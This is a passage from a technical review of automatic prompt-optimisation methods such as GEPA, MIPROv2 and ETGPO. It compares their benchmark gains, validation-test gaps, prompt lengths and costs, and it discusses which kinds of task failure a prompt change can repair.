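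Even the plain prompt's scores differ between the two papers. On AIME with GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues report 49.3% for the plain prompt and Chen reports 40.0%, so Chen's score after optimisation with GEPA is lower than Agrawal and colleagues' score before it. With Qwen3 8B, the plain prompt scored 27.3% in Agrawal and colleagues' paper and 47.3% in Chen's. That 20-point gap is too large for chance, so some part of the set-up probably differed. The company should therefore measure its plain prompt with the same code, on the same tickets and in the same week as the optimised one.

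### Gaps between validation and test

The control's validation scores were far above its test scores:

| Task and model | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 96.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| IFBench, Qwen3 8B | 88.3 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 8B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 11.4 |

Chen attributes the gaps to small validation sets and to the winning prompt having scored well partly by luck. That is plausible for AIME with GPT-4.1 mini, since the best of 20 equally good prompts would score about 24 points above its true accuracy on 15 problems. But the IFBench runs used 30 validation examples, for which the same calculation gives only about 17 points, well short of the 45-point gap. The rest probably arises because the IFBench test uses kinds of constraint that are absent from the training and validation examples. Agrawal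 and colleagues, whose protocol Chen follows, deliberately built it that way. A support desk would see the same effect if it tuned a prompt on last year's tickets and then launched a new product.

The choice of validation examples also matters. In single runs with Qwen3 8B on AIME, Chen compared the first 15 of the 45 available problems, a random 15, and all 45. The first 15 gave a validation score of 73.3% and a test score of 46.0%, the random 15 gave 66.7% and 55.3%, and all 45 gave 55.6% and 53.3%. The larger set therefore mainly made the validation score more accurate.

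More search can also lower the test score. When Chen tripled the control's budget on LiveBench-Math to 1,860 rollouts, the validation score rose and the test score fell, leaving gaps of 21.0 and 13.5 points between them in two runs. Each extra candidate is another chance for a prompt to score well on validation by luck, so a team should set the budget in advance, or stop when new winners no longer score higher on a second held-out set that is separate from the final test set.

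### Relative error reduction

A gain of 8 points means more when the starting score is 90% than when it is 40%. Chen therefore also reports the relative error reduction, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closes. If B is the plain prompt's score and M the optimised one's, both in per cent, it is

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{M - B}{100 - B} \times 100\%$$

On PUPA, the control's score rose from 80.81 to 94.09, which is 69% of the 19.19 points it could have gained. On AIME, it rose from 40 to 48, which is 13% of the possible 60 points. The PUPA gain is less than twice the AIME gain in points, but about five times as large as a share of the possible gain.

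On average over the six tasks, the control removed 26.2% of the errors, GEPA 24.2% and MIPROv2 12.7%. The control leads only because it did better on PUPA, where GEPA removed 48%. Over the other five tasks, GEPA averaged 19.3% and the control 17.6%. Relative error reduction gives most weight to tasks where the plain prompt is already good, and it assumes a perfect score is possible. If two staff members would disagree on the label for one ticket in ten, a prompt that raises the score from 80% to 90% has probably fixed everything it can, but its relative error reduction is only 50%.

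### Prompt length and running costs

The control produced the shortest prompts on all six tasks. Its prompts totalled about 360 tokens per pipeline on average, compared with 1,530 for GEPA and 1,840 for MIPROv2. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. In Chen's runs, GEPA's prompts were at most 1.7 times shorter, and they were longer than MIPROv2's on both maths tasks.

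GEPA's prompts are long partly because its standard request instructs the model to record every niche fact about the task that it finds in the examples. On PUPA, this produced a prompt of about 6,000 characters that included exceptions from particular training cases. These exceptions were of little use on the test questions. The control's prompt for removing private details has 742 characters and one general rule, and the control scored 4 points higher.

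The company pays for the full prompt on every ticket. At 40 cents per million input tokens, the rate used in Chen's cost figures, GEPA's extra 1,170 tokens cost about $4.70 per 10,000 tickets. After about 8,000 tickets, this extra cost exceeds the $3.64 the control saved on the search. Providers often charge less for text that repeats from call to call, which would raise that number of tickets.

A longer prompt can cost less to run if it shortens the answers. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA's maths prompt cut DeepSeek's average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. A cost comparison should therefore use the total cost of running a sample of real inputs, including the text the model writes.

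### Removing reinforcement learning from StablePrompt

Chen also applied the control to StablePrompt, a 2024 reinforcement learning method in which one model writes prompts for another. Training adjusts the prompt-writing model's weights so that prompts like the successful ones become more likely. The control omits these weight updates but keeps everything else the same, including the random examples and the list of best prompts so far. Both models were Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from 2024, and each result is an average of three runs.

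| Tasks | With reinforcement learning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification (GLUE and SuperGLUE) | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Text classification (BIG-Bench) | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Text generation (BIG-Bench) | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| 24 small language tasks, 30 passes over the data | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| The same, 100 passes for the control only | not run | 48.6 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 55.9 | 54.1 |

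Learning did not measurably improve scores on classification. It added 2 to 4 points on the other tasks, but on the small language tasks the control caught up after searching more than three times as long. Chen did not give the trained writer the same extra time, so it might have regained its lead. The scores for both methods are somewhat too high because Chen reports the best test score among five finalists.

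The control cost $1.35 to $1.93 per classification run, about a third of the cost with reinforcement learning. It ran slightly longer, so the saving came from renting a graphics card at about $0.40 an hour instead of the $1.50 card used for training.

### What the audit leaves open

In the six-task comparison, Chen ran each method once per task and model, except in a few cases where the control has several logged runs and the table shows the one with the best validation score. The rollout counts cover only one run, so they may understate how much the control searched. The budgets were also unequal, so the comparison doesn't show what GEPA would have scored with 620 rollouts, or the control with 3,593 on IFBench. The control also differs from GEPA in several ways, so GEPA's lead on HotpotQA could come from its written feedback, its pool of prompts or its larger number of rollouts.

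The audit did not cover coding, summarisation or tasks that use tools. Results on these tasks are generally harder to check because the scores often come from a model judge, and variation in its scoring adds to the luck in the winner's score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimiser used a judge's scores on 24 validation tasks to choose prompts for a research agent. The winner scored 0.034 higher on validation than on new topics in one run and 0.160 higher in another, so a team could not have estimated the gap from a single run.

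## Which kinds of task gain and which do not

In Chen's audit, the size of the gain depended far more on the task than on whether GEPA or a simple search wrote the prompts. Some of the gains probably come from an unused answer format, as on HelpSteer2, but a team can't easily tell in advance which tasks have one.

### Edits that go with gains and losses

Most studies compare a finished prompt with the starting one. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, by Gong and Wen, compares each prompt with the version just before it, to see which kinds of edit came with which changes in accuracy. Gong and Wen collected logs from three optimisers (MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA) working with five models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. They sorted 11 benchmarks into five groups:

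| Group | Benchmarks | Average accuracy at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | CommonsenseQA, causal judgement, disambiguation | 70% |
| Maths | GSM8K, MultiArith | 97% |
| Logic | Boolean expressions, coin flip | 81% |
| Sequential | Last letters, ListOps | 75% |
| Multi-hop | StrategyQA, date understanding | 75% |

The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy. Another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA served only as a rough check on the direction of the effects. GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 qualities, such as how much irrelevant content it contained and how much it told the model to monitor its own reasoning. A program also searched the newly added words for phrases such as "make sure to" and "briefly".

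Averaging the gains from each kind of edit would mislead, because optimisers don't choose their edits at random. Suppose an optimiser adds a reminder to eight of ten weak prompts but only two of ten good ones, and edits the rest in other ways. If any edit to a weak prompt gains 10 points and any edit to a good one gains nothing, the edits with a reminder gain 8 points on average and the others gain 2. Reminders then appear to be worth 6 points more than other edits, although they work no better on either kind of prompt.

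Gong and Wen corrected for this with inverse probability weighting. A statistical model estimates how likely each edit was to add a reminder, given the prompt's length, accuracy, demonstrations and other features before the edit. Edits that added a reminder when that was unlikely, or left one out when adding one was likely, then count for more. In the example, one in five edits to good prompts adds a reminder, so each of those counts five times, while a reminder on a weak prompt counts 1.25 times. Weak and good prompts then have equal weight among the edits with reminders, and also among the edits without. Both averages come to 5 points, and the false benefit disappears.

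With 60 tests on GPT-4o's ratings alone, about three would look significant by chance, so Gong and Wen applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Four findings remained significant. Each figure is the weighted difference in accuracy gain between edits that added the feature and edits that did not.

| What the edit added | Task group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Maths | −10.3 points |
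| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Irrelevant content | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |

The finding about brevity is the best supported. It holds on both logic benchmarks, with differences of −9.9 points on Boolean expressions and −7.1 on coin flip, where the model must track whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips. A plausible cause is that a model trying to be brief may skip steps it needs.

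The maths finding is much weaker. A prompt that starts at 97% can gain at most 3 points but can lose 97, so nearly any edit with a large effect will be harmful. Most of the effect also comes from MultiArith, a set of simple word problems. Before weighting, edits with reminders did 27.7 points worse on MultiArith (64 edits) and 1.9 points worse on GSM8K (14 edits). A loss of 28 points on easy sums looks more like the result of a broken answer format than of bad advice. One inserted reminder began, "Ensure that both outputs clearly explain how the final solution was reached". A model that followed it by putting an explanation where the metric requires a number would fail every question. Gong and Wen did not test whether this caused the loss.

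The two findings on sequential tasks probably come from a single word puzzle. Gong and Wen list two sequential benchmarks, last letters and ListOps, and conclude that all four of their findings involve at least two benchmarks per group. Their appendix, however, attributes both sequential findings to last letters alone, in which the model joins the last letters of several words, and the breakdown by benchmark omits ListOps. The evidence on irrelevant content is also inconsistent. They use word count to check GPT-4o's ratings of irrelevant content, but on sequential tasks longer prompts went with gains of 9.7 points. The edit counts are doubtful too. The appendix gives 2,088 edits for last letters and the two logic benchmarks, which would leave only 7 of the 2,095 DSPy edits for all other benchmarks, yet it also lists 203 edits on GSM8K that inserted reasoning phrases. The appendix counts may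 include edits from the other optimisers.

All the data are observational, as Gong and Wen stress. Optimisers may add reminders after a run of failures, and the weighting adjusts for the prompt's state before the edit but not for the search that led to it. Edits also combine changes, with 24% of pairs adding both a reminder and reasoning phrases. A small experiment shows that this can matter. Reasoning phrases inserted by optimisers were associated with slightly lower maths scores, but when Gong and Wen added a step-by-step instruction with a marker for the final answer, a small Qwen model went from solving 7 of 25 GSM8K problems to solving 15.

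The findings also don't predict which new tasks will gain. Gong and Wen combined them into a score for how receptive each type of task should be, but on types left out of the calculation the score did worse than guessing (0.26, where 0.5 is chance). Starting accuracy was hardly more useful, as the rank correlation between the room left for improvement and the gain was only 0.05. If the support company's optimised prompt contains new reminders or requests for brevity, the company can still take the simple precaution of deleting them and scoring the prompt again on the validation tickets.

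### Translation and language checking

Puzzles like these rarely have an expert who already writes prompts for them, but commercial translation does. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) compares three prompts on each of three tasks at Smartling, a translation company: an expert's prompt, a plain DSPy signature, and the same signature after a light run of GEPA. The tasks were inserting glossary terms missing from a translation, translating, and language quality assessment, which means identifying the errors in a translation and their type and severity. Professional linguists supplied the reference answers, and each task had about 1,000 test examples.

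The table gives translation scores in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a text matches a human translation. Error detection scores are F1 for deciding whether a translation contains an error, with the whole assessment made in a single call. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B date from 2025 and the other models from 2026.

| Model | Translation: expert | Translation: plain | Translation: GEPA | Error detection: expert | Error detection: plain | Error detection: GEPA |
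|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.6 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

On translation, GEPA changed the plain prompt's score by between −0.7 and +1.1 points. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues write that gains over the plain prompt were largest and most consistent in translation and quality assessment, but these figures don't support that for translation. The effect was probably small because these models can already translate, and the inputs included the style guide and glossary where a customer had them. The expert's prompt clearly beat GEPA's only with Gemini.

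In translation with a glossary, GEPA helped most when the task was split into three calls. With a single call, the expert's and GEPA's prompts were within 3 points of each other on the share of required terms that appeared in the translation. With three calls (finding the problem, correcting it and checking the result), the expert's prompts fell to 77% with GPT-4.1 mini and 82% with GPT-5.4 mini, while GEPA's reached 91% with both. GEPA therefore fixed a weakness that splitting the task had introduced, since the expert's prompt had already reached 86% and 90% in a single call. The GEPA figures are slightly inflated, because each is the best test result from three runs with different metrics.

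In quality assessment, the expert's prompt detected errors best with all five models, and its lead was significant with three. GEPA detected errors better than the plain prompt with three models and worse with two. It was better at naming the type of error, raising F1 for this from 0.33 to 0.49 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 0.41 to 0.51 with Gemini. The metric probably explains some of this. In the single-call version, correctly judging a faulty translation was worth half the score, and identifying the type and severity of its errors was worth the rest. When detection had its own call and metric, GEPA raised the detection score by 7 to 25 points over the plain prompt, but it still scored below the expert's single-call prompt.

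Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because GEPA learned from labelled examples and the expert's prompts in principle needed none. They suggest starting GEPA from the expert's prompt but did not test this. All the scores came from automatic measures, so a translation that a customer would prefer could score lower.

### Extracting facts from text

Labelled examples help more when the task depends on conventions that a short request can't convey. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) had models turn text into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Gabriel Maura, member of, Royal Spanish Academy", using only relations from a list supplied with the text. They ran three optimisers with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and tested the prompts on 1,500 passages from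 the SynthIE dataset.

With 100 allowed relations, the plain prompt had an F1 of 0.62. DSPy's MIPROv2 raised it to 0.72, APE to 0.69 and TextGrad to 0.67. The plain prompt for DSPy was only a list of field names, so some of the gain comes from describing the task at all. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues then made the task harder by lengthening the list:

| Allowed relations | Plain prompt | MIPROv2 | Gain |
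|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 600 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 800 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The gain rose unevenly as the list grew. The paper also reports that the gain rose with longer texts, but its figures show no clear trend. For instance, joining ten related passages into one input left the gain at 0.09.

Most of the improvement came from recall, the share of the expected triples that the model found, which rose from 0.59 to 0.71 while precision rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Worked examples would have this effect because they show how thoroughly the reference answers list the facts in a passage. The transfer test supports this explanation. A prompt tuned on REBEL, a similar dataset built from Wikipedia abstracts, scored 0.63 on SynthIE, against 0.62 for the plain prompt and 0.70 for a prompt tuned on SynthIE. With a simpler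 output format, the prompt tuned on REBEL scored below the plain one (0.59 against 0.63). If the gain had come from a better general description of the task, much more of it would have carried over to SynthIE.

The support company's tickets are more like this task than like translation, because the staff have rules about double labels. If the company tunes the prompt on one product's tickets, it will probably lose much of the gain on another product whose staff label differently.

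### Agents that work with tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database. A long task gives a prompt more chances to help or to break something. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on tasks modelled on real company work at the software firm UiPath. GPT-5, released in 2025, ran the agents and also wrote the prompts. Their own optimiser, ReAPO, uses an agent that reads the failures, revises the prompt and reverts changes that make things worse.

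| Task (GPT-5) | Plain prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up insurance claims and recommending appeals | 57.3 | 90.3 | 80.2 |
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Answering questions about products | 83.7 | 73.3 | 92.6 |
| Routing customer enquiries | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

On the fifth task, writing database queries, ReAPO scored 4.1 points higher than GEPA. The gains on insurance claims and meetings are far larger than the noise, with 95% confidence intervals of only a few points either way. GEPA's 10-point loss on product questions is also larger than the noise, though GEPA had no separate validation set in this test and chose its prompts using the examples it had learned from. For customer enquiries, every revision disrupted the routing agent's tool calls, so both optimisers returned the original prompt. The intervals probably reflect repeated tests of one finished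 prompt per method, so another search might give quite different results.

Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested why agents gain, using GPT-4.1 mini to run them. In one version, the optimiser saw only the overall score after each round, not the records of what the agent had done. On database queries this hardly mattered (76.5 against 77.1 with the records). On meetings, this version scored 36.1, compared with 71.1 with the records and 51.4 for the plain prompt. GPT-5 already knows how people write database queries, so it can advise another model without seeing its mistakes, but it has to read the records to learn how one company's calendar tool reports a conflict.

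Results on four public tests show the same pattern. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, and averaged five runs on tasks not used in the optimisation. The columns show GEPA's results with different models writing the prompt revisions.

| Test (gpt-oss-120b) | Starting prompt | GEPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | GEPA with Claude Opus 5 |
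|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text game | 66.9 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| AppWorld: everyday tasks across several apps | 8.9 | 38.0 | 52.9 |
| τ-bench: customer service for a shop | 52.0 | 75.4 | 82.9 |
| WebArena: tasks on four websites | 72.4 (73.1 in the Opus runs) | 78.7 | 79.5 |

The tasks in each test share an environment, so a lesson about how one app expects a date, for example, helps on every later task that uses the app. The gain was smallest on WebArena, where Yu and colleagues expected many misleading failures. If a shop's purchase button is temporarily broken, an optimiser may advise the agent to look for another way to buy, which is wrong once the button works again. Their own tool skips tasks that seem to fail for such reasons and shows the optimiser past successes on the same task. It raised the WebArena score by 9.7 points when Gemini wrote the revisions and 11.4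 when Opus did, compared with about 6 for GEPA in both cases.

A shorter search made almost no difference on similar tasks. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), from Netflix, used GEPA to revise the descriptions of an agent's tools, which the model reads as part of its prompt. It ran each held-out customer service task in τ²-bench-verified 30 times with GPT-4.1. Success rates moved by less than a point in all three areas (airline, retail and telecom), and the longer descriptions made each task 13% to 21% more expensive. GEPA ran for only one round, so this is weak evidence about a full search. Editing the tools' code as well as their descriptions raised the telecom score from 29.5% to 36.75%, the only significant gain among the methods tested. One such edit made a tool return the customer's remaining data, so the agent no longer had to subtract usage from the limit.

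Better tool descriptions can still save money. On three tool servers that Netflix staff use, editing the descriptions cut tool calls by 24% to 33%, but the number of completed tasks rose on only one server, from six to eight out of 11.

Smaller parts of an agent have gained less. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a second model checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Hand-written instructions for this checker already scored about 90% on two parts of a tool-calling benchmark. GEPA's instructions scored 1.5 and 2.8 points higher, but were 4.5 times as long, at 1,599 tokens.

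### Coding

Controlled results on coding are scarce. *PromptResponse* (2026) notes that research on prompt optimisation has concentrated on tasks such as question answering, and that code generation is under-investigated. There is some evidence that better prompts could improve coding agents, though it comes from a prompt written by hand. *BeyondSWE* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its default prompt and with one that encourages it to search while coding. The average score over four kinds of task rose from 48.5 to 56.7 with the search prompt. The gain was 19 points on fixes that need specialist knowledge and almost nothing on building a program from its documentation. As on HelpSteer2, the prompt seems to have led the model to use an ability it already had.

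Searches by optimisers have found less. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran GEPA on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works at a computer's command line. With GPT-5.5 and two attempts per task, successes rose from 15 to 17 out of 24, on the same tasks that GEPA had learned from. On ten new tasks, the reported pass rates imply that the optimised agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, against 10 for the original. A difference of three attempts may be luck, and Wang and colleagues sell a rival optimiser that did better. But GEPA's prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about individual tasks that were unlikely to help on others.

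Terminal-Bench tasks range from cryptography to protein design and have little in common, which is probably why GEPA did so much better on Yu and colleagues' tests. A company's own coding work may be closer to AppWorld, since its repositories share tools, conventions and test commands, but none of these experiments tested that.

*Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to optimise the instruction a coding system follows when choosing which of several specialised agents should take each problem. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 score rose from 46.6% to 50.0%, probably a gain of two tasks out of 58, judging by the percentages. The score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, fell from 66.4% to 66.0%.

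### Gains by type of task

The table compares optimised prompts with the plain or starting prompt, on examples outside the training set unless noted. Many of the ranges come from one or two studies, and the reasons given are mostly inferences.

| Type of task | Evidence | Size of gain | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | GEPA on HotpotQA and HoVer with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B (2025), in Agrawal and colleagues and in Chen; HotpotQA with two 2026 models, in Giummarra and colleagues | 5 to 31 points on the 2025 models, none on the 2026 ones | The starting prompts gave each step only a bare request, and newer models seem to need less guidance |
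| Extracting facts to a fixed scheme | Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 5 to 17 points of F1, mostly gone when tuned on other data | Examples show which facts the reference answers include |
| Translation | Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues, five models (2025–26) | −0.7 to +1.1 points of BLEU | The models can already translate from a plain request |
| Finding and naming translation errors in one call | The same study | −4 to +11 points for finding errors, 0 to +16 for naming them | Labels teach the categories, but experts know better what counts as an error |
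| Judging answers, open requests and summaries | Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Up to 7 points on HelpSteer2, about zero or below elsewhere | The model had an unused answer format on one task only |
| Simple arithmetic | Gong and Wen, five models (2024–25) | At most 3 points, with losses more likely | The models start at 97% |
| Competition maths | Agrawal and colleagues, Chen, Giummarra and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, small and mid-sized models (2025–26) | 0 to 10 points with GEPA | Clearer answer formats help, but different problems favour different prompts |
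| Agents in one company or environment | Dumitrescu and colleagues, GPT-5 (2025); Yu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | −10 to +44 points with GEPA, most often above 15 | Every task depends on tools and rules that the model can't know beforehand |
| Command-line and coding tasks | Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 (2026); *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* | About 8 points on the tuned tasks, −15 on new ones; −0.4 to +3.4 for choosing an agent | The tasks have few rules in common |

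## Which failures a prompt change can repair

Tasks of the same type can fail for different reasons, so a team will usually learn more from its own failures than from the table of gains by task. Before paying for a search, somebody who knows the work should read ten to thirty failed outputs and note why each one failed. A new prompt can probably help if most of them failed because the prompt left out a rule, but not if most failed because an import script cut off the end of the text.

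### Seven causes of failure

The table lists the causes in a sensible order for checking them, starting with the reference answer and the input because a mistake in either can make a sound answer look like bad reasoning. In the last column, "experiment" means researchers changed a prompt or pipeline and measured the result, and "reasoning" means an inference that nobody has tested directly.

| Cause | How to check | Can wording repair it? | What else could | Basis |
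|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | A second person answers without seeing the reference | No, and the optimiser may learn the mistake | Correcting the reference | Case reports |
| Bad input from an earlier step | Put in a correct input by hand and rerun the step | Not in this step's prompt | Repairing the earlier step, or adding one | Experiment |
| Wrong format | Tidy the answer by hand and score it again | Usually | Code that enforces the format, or a higher output limit | Experiment |
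| Unstated rule | Ask whether a capable newcomer could have known it from the prompt | Yes, if the reference answers follow the rule consistently | Worked examples | Experiment |
| Missing facts | Paste the fact into the input and rerun | Only if the facts are few and stable | Retrieval (searching documents for the facts) or a lookup tool | Experiment for retrieval, reasoning for the rest |
| Misread question | Ask the model to restate the request | Often | Another model | Before-and-after data only |
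| Faulty calculation or reasoning | Supply every rule and fact and see whether it still fails | Sometimes, by a few points | A calculator, code or a stronger model | Experiment for wording, reasoning for the rest |

An unstated rule differs from a missing fact mostly in quantity. "Slow pages count as bugs" is one line that rarely changes. Customers' current plans amount to thousands of facts that change daily, so the model has to look them up. A failure with two causes counts as repairable only if a new prompt can fix both.

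### Formats and unstated rules

*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco system in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a pipeline, reads each step's output and separates failures that a prompt edit could fix from those that need a change to the pipeline. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent sorted 38 failures into 13 answers that were too wordy for the exact-match metric, 8 refusals and 17 wrong answers. Adding a rule that required the shortest possible answer raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a second rule, against refusing, raised it to 70.3%. FAPO then attributed the remaining failures to searches that had missed the evidence.

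The rule for the more common failure helped more, but the counts did not predict how much each rule would help. Wordy answers were 34% of the sorted failures, and the rule on length removed 44% of the errors. Refusals were 21%, but the rule against them removed only about 8%, probably because a model without the evidence can only guess. Forbidding refusals suits HotpotQA because every question has an answer, but if the support company told its reply module never to say "I don't know", the module would start making up refund dates.

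For unstated rules, the best evidence comes from CTIBench-RCM, a security task in which the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and picks its underlying weakness from 263 codes. The reference answers follow the conventions of a public vulnerability database, which often prefers a general code where an expert might choose a more specific one. On this task, FAPO could change only the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy on 827 test cases rose from 72.1% to 76.1% with a list of rules such as "use the general code for every buffer overflow". An 8-billion-parameter security model rose from 63.9% to 71.0% with a two-line prompt that mentioned the conventions, but long lists of rules made it worse at returning a readable code. Most of the remaining errors involved ambiguous labels, especially for buffer overflows, and rewording the prompt can't fix errors that arise because the labels break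 the convention.

Some badly formed answers come from a model's settings rather than the wording of its prompt. GPT-5.4 mini often returned very short or malformed answers on maths when its hidden reasoning and visible answer shared a limit of 16,000 tokens. According to Kassianik and colleagues' logs, it became competitive only after they raised the limit to between 24,000 and 28,000 tokens and increased its reasoning effort.

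### Writing guidance for the most common mistakes

An optimiser can also do the sorting itself. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, introduced a method called ETGPO, which works in four steps:

1. Run the plain prompt five times on every validation example and keep all the failures.
2. Show a model the failures six at a time, with the correct answers. The model finds the earliest mistake in each and assigns it to a category, reusing existing categories where it can.
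3. Drop any category that occurs in only one problem, and keep the ten with the most failures.
4. Have the model write advice for each category, with a wrong and a right example, and append it to the original prompt.

On the support tickets, a category of failure might be "returns one label when the customer has two problems". ETGPO writes a single prompt, without comparing candidates as GEPA and MIPROv2 do. Singh and colleagues tested the three methods on six tasks in maths, logic and question answering, with GPT-4.1 writing the prompts. The table shows each method's average test accuracy and the tokens its search used per task.

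| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens | DeepSeek V3.1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 66.1% | none | 74.2% | none |
| MIPROv2 | 67.2% | 10.5 million | 77.2% | 13.2 million |
| GEPA | 67.7% | 6.5 million | 75.9% | 6.3 million |
| ETGPO | 69.1% | 2.3 million | 77.5% | 2.0 million |

ETGPO's token saving is more certain than its lead in accuracy. It used the fewest tokens on all six tasks with both models. Singh and colleagues ran each optimiser only once per task and repeated only the final test, so their confidence intervals don't include the variation between optimisation runs. Given how much GEPA's results vary from run to run, a lead of one or two points could disappear in a repeat.

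The gains also differed by cause of failure. They were largest on FOLIO, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements; GPT-4.1 mini improved from 75.1% to 81.3%. Gains were 2 to 5 points on competition maths and one point or less on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that the MMLU-Pro questions need specific facts that general advice can't supply, and that retrieval might work better, but they didn't test this.

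With the new guidance, failures fell in all but one of the most common categories on FOLIO and the AIME maths problems. But Singh and colleagues counted them on the same examples that had supplied the mistakes, so this doesn't show that the advice works on new inputs. They also skipped the sorting and passed ten raw failures straight to the model that writes the advice. This raised the score on FOLIO's validation examples from 72.5% to 77.1%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 79.5%.

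### What happens after each diagnosis

Researchers can learn which kinds of failure respond to new wording by tracking them across prompt revisions. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) did this with an optimiser called RPT in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*. In each round, RPT runs the current prompt on the whole training set, and a model writes up to three diagnoses of each failure. RPT groups similar diagnoses and reports the large groups to a second model, which revises the prompt. The second model also receives the reports from earlier rounds, so it can tell which problems remained after previous edits.

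With GPT-4.1 doing the tasks and GPT-5 revising the prompts, RPT raised the test score from 55.5% to 68.4% on HotpotQA, from 58.1 to 70.5 on LiveBench-Math and from 72.3% to 84.0% on Formula, a set of financial calculations. GEPA's final score on LiveBench-Math was much lower, at 46.2, but GEPA had started from a different prompt that scored 40.6. With three other models revising the prompts, the gain on Formula was less than 2 points.

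Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then sorted the diagnoses from the GPT-5 runs into ten types per task and averaged the change in training score in the round after each type appeared:

- On HotpotQA, some of the largest gains came after errors in choosing the answer. For example, the model copied the wrong stretch of text, or gave a full date when the question asked for a year. Failures to connect facts from several passages also preceded large gains.
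- On LiveBench-Math, scores generally rose after a diagnosis, but errors in arithmetic, algebra and the use of definitions often lasted through several revisions.
- On Formula, the types barely differed. Small gains came after most of them, probably because several types of error occurred in the same rounds.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues stress that these are before-and-after averages, which don't show that fixing a particular type of failure caused the gain. Every type of failure in a round gets credit for that round's whole change. On HotpotQA the largest gain came early, so any failure that was common at the start will seem highly repairable. Wrong stretches of text were also among the longest-lasting failures there, so the large gains didn't mean the problem had gone away.

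Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. An instruction such as "return only the year" specifies exactly what to do, but following "check your algebra" takes a skill the model may not have. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that fixing deeper maths errors and mistakes about specialist conventions may require better tools, outside checks, retrieval, fine-tuning or a different model.

### Failures that start earlier in a pipeline

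In a pipeline, a bad output may be caused by a mistake in an earlier module. Suppose the company's labelling module returns only "billing" for the double-charge ticket. The reply module then writes a good answer about billing, but the customer still can't sign in. Rewriting the reply prompt would be a mistake, because the error came from the labelling module. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts of different modules rarely interact, but a wrong label still passes from one module to the next.

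*TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways TextGrad's comments can go wrong in a long pipeline. First, a comment can become too vague by the time it reaches the module at fault. In one case, the right answer was Chevrolet's "Big Block" engine, but the module responsible for search terms received only a request for better retrieval of Chevrolet engine types. Second, a later module can receive an instruction to make up for an earlier module's error. Third, an earlier module that worked correctly can get the blame for a later module's error.

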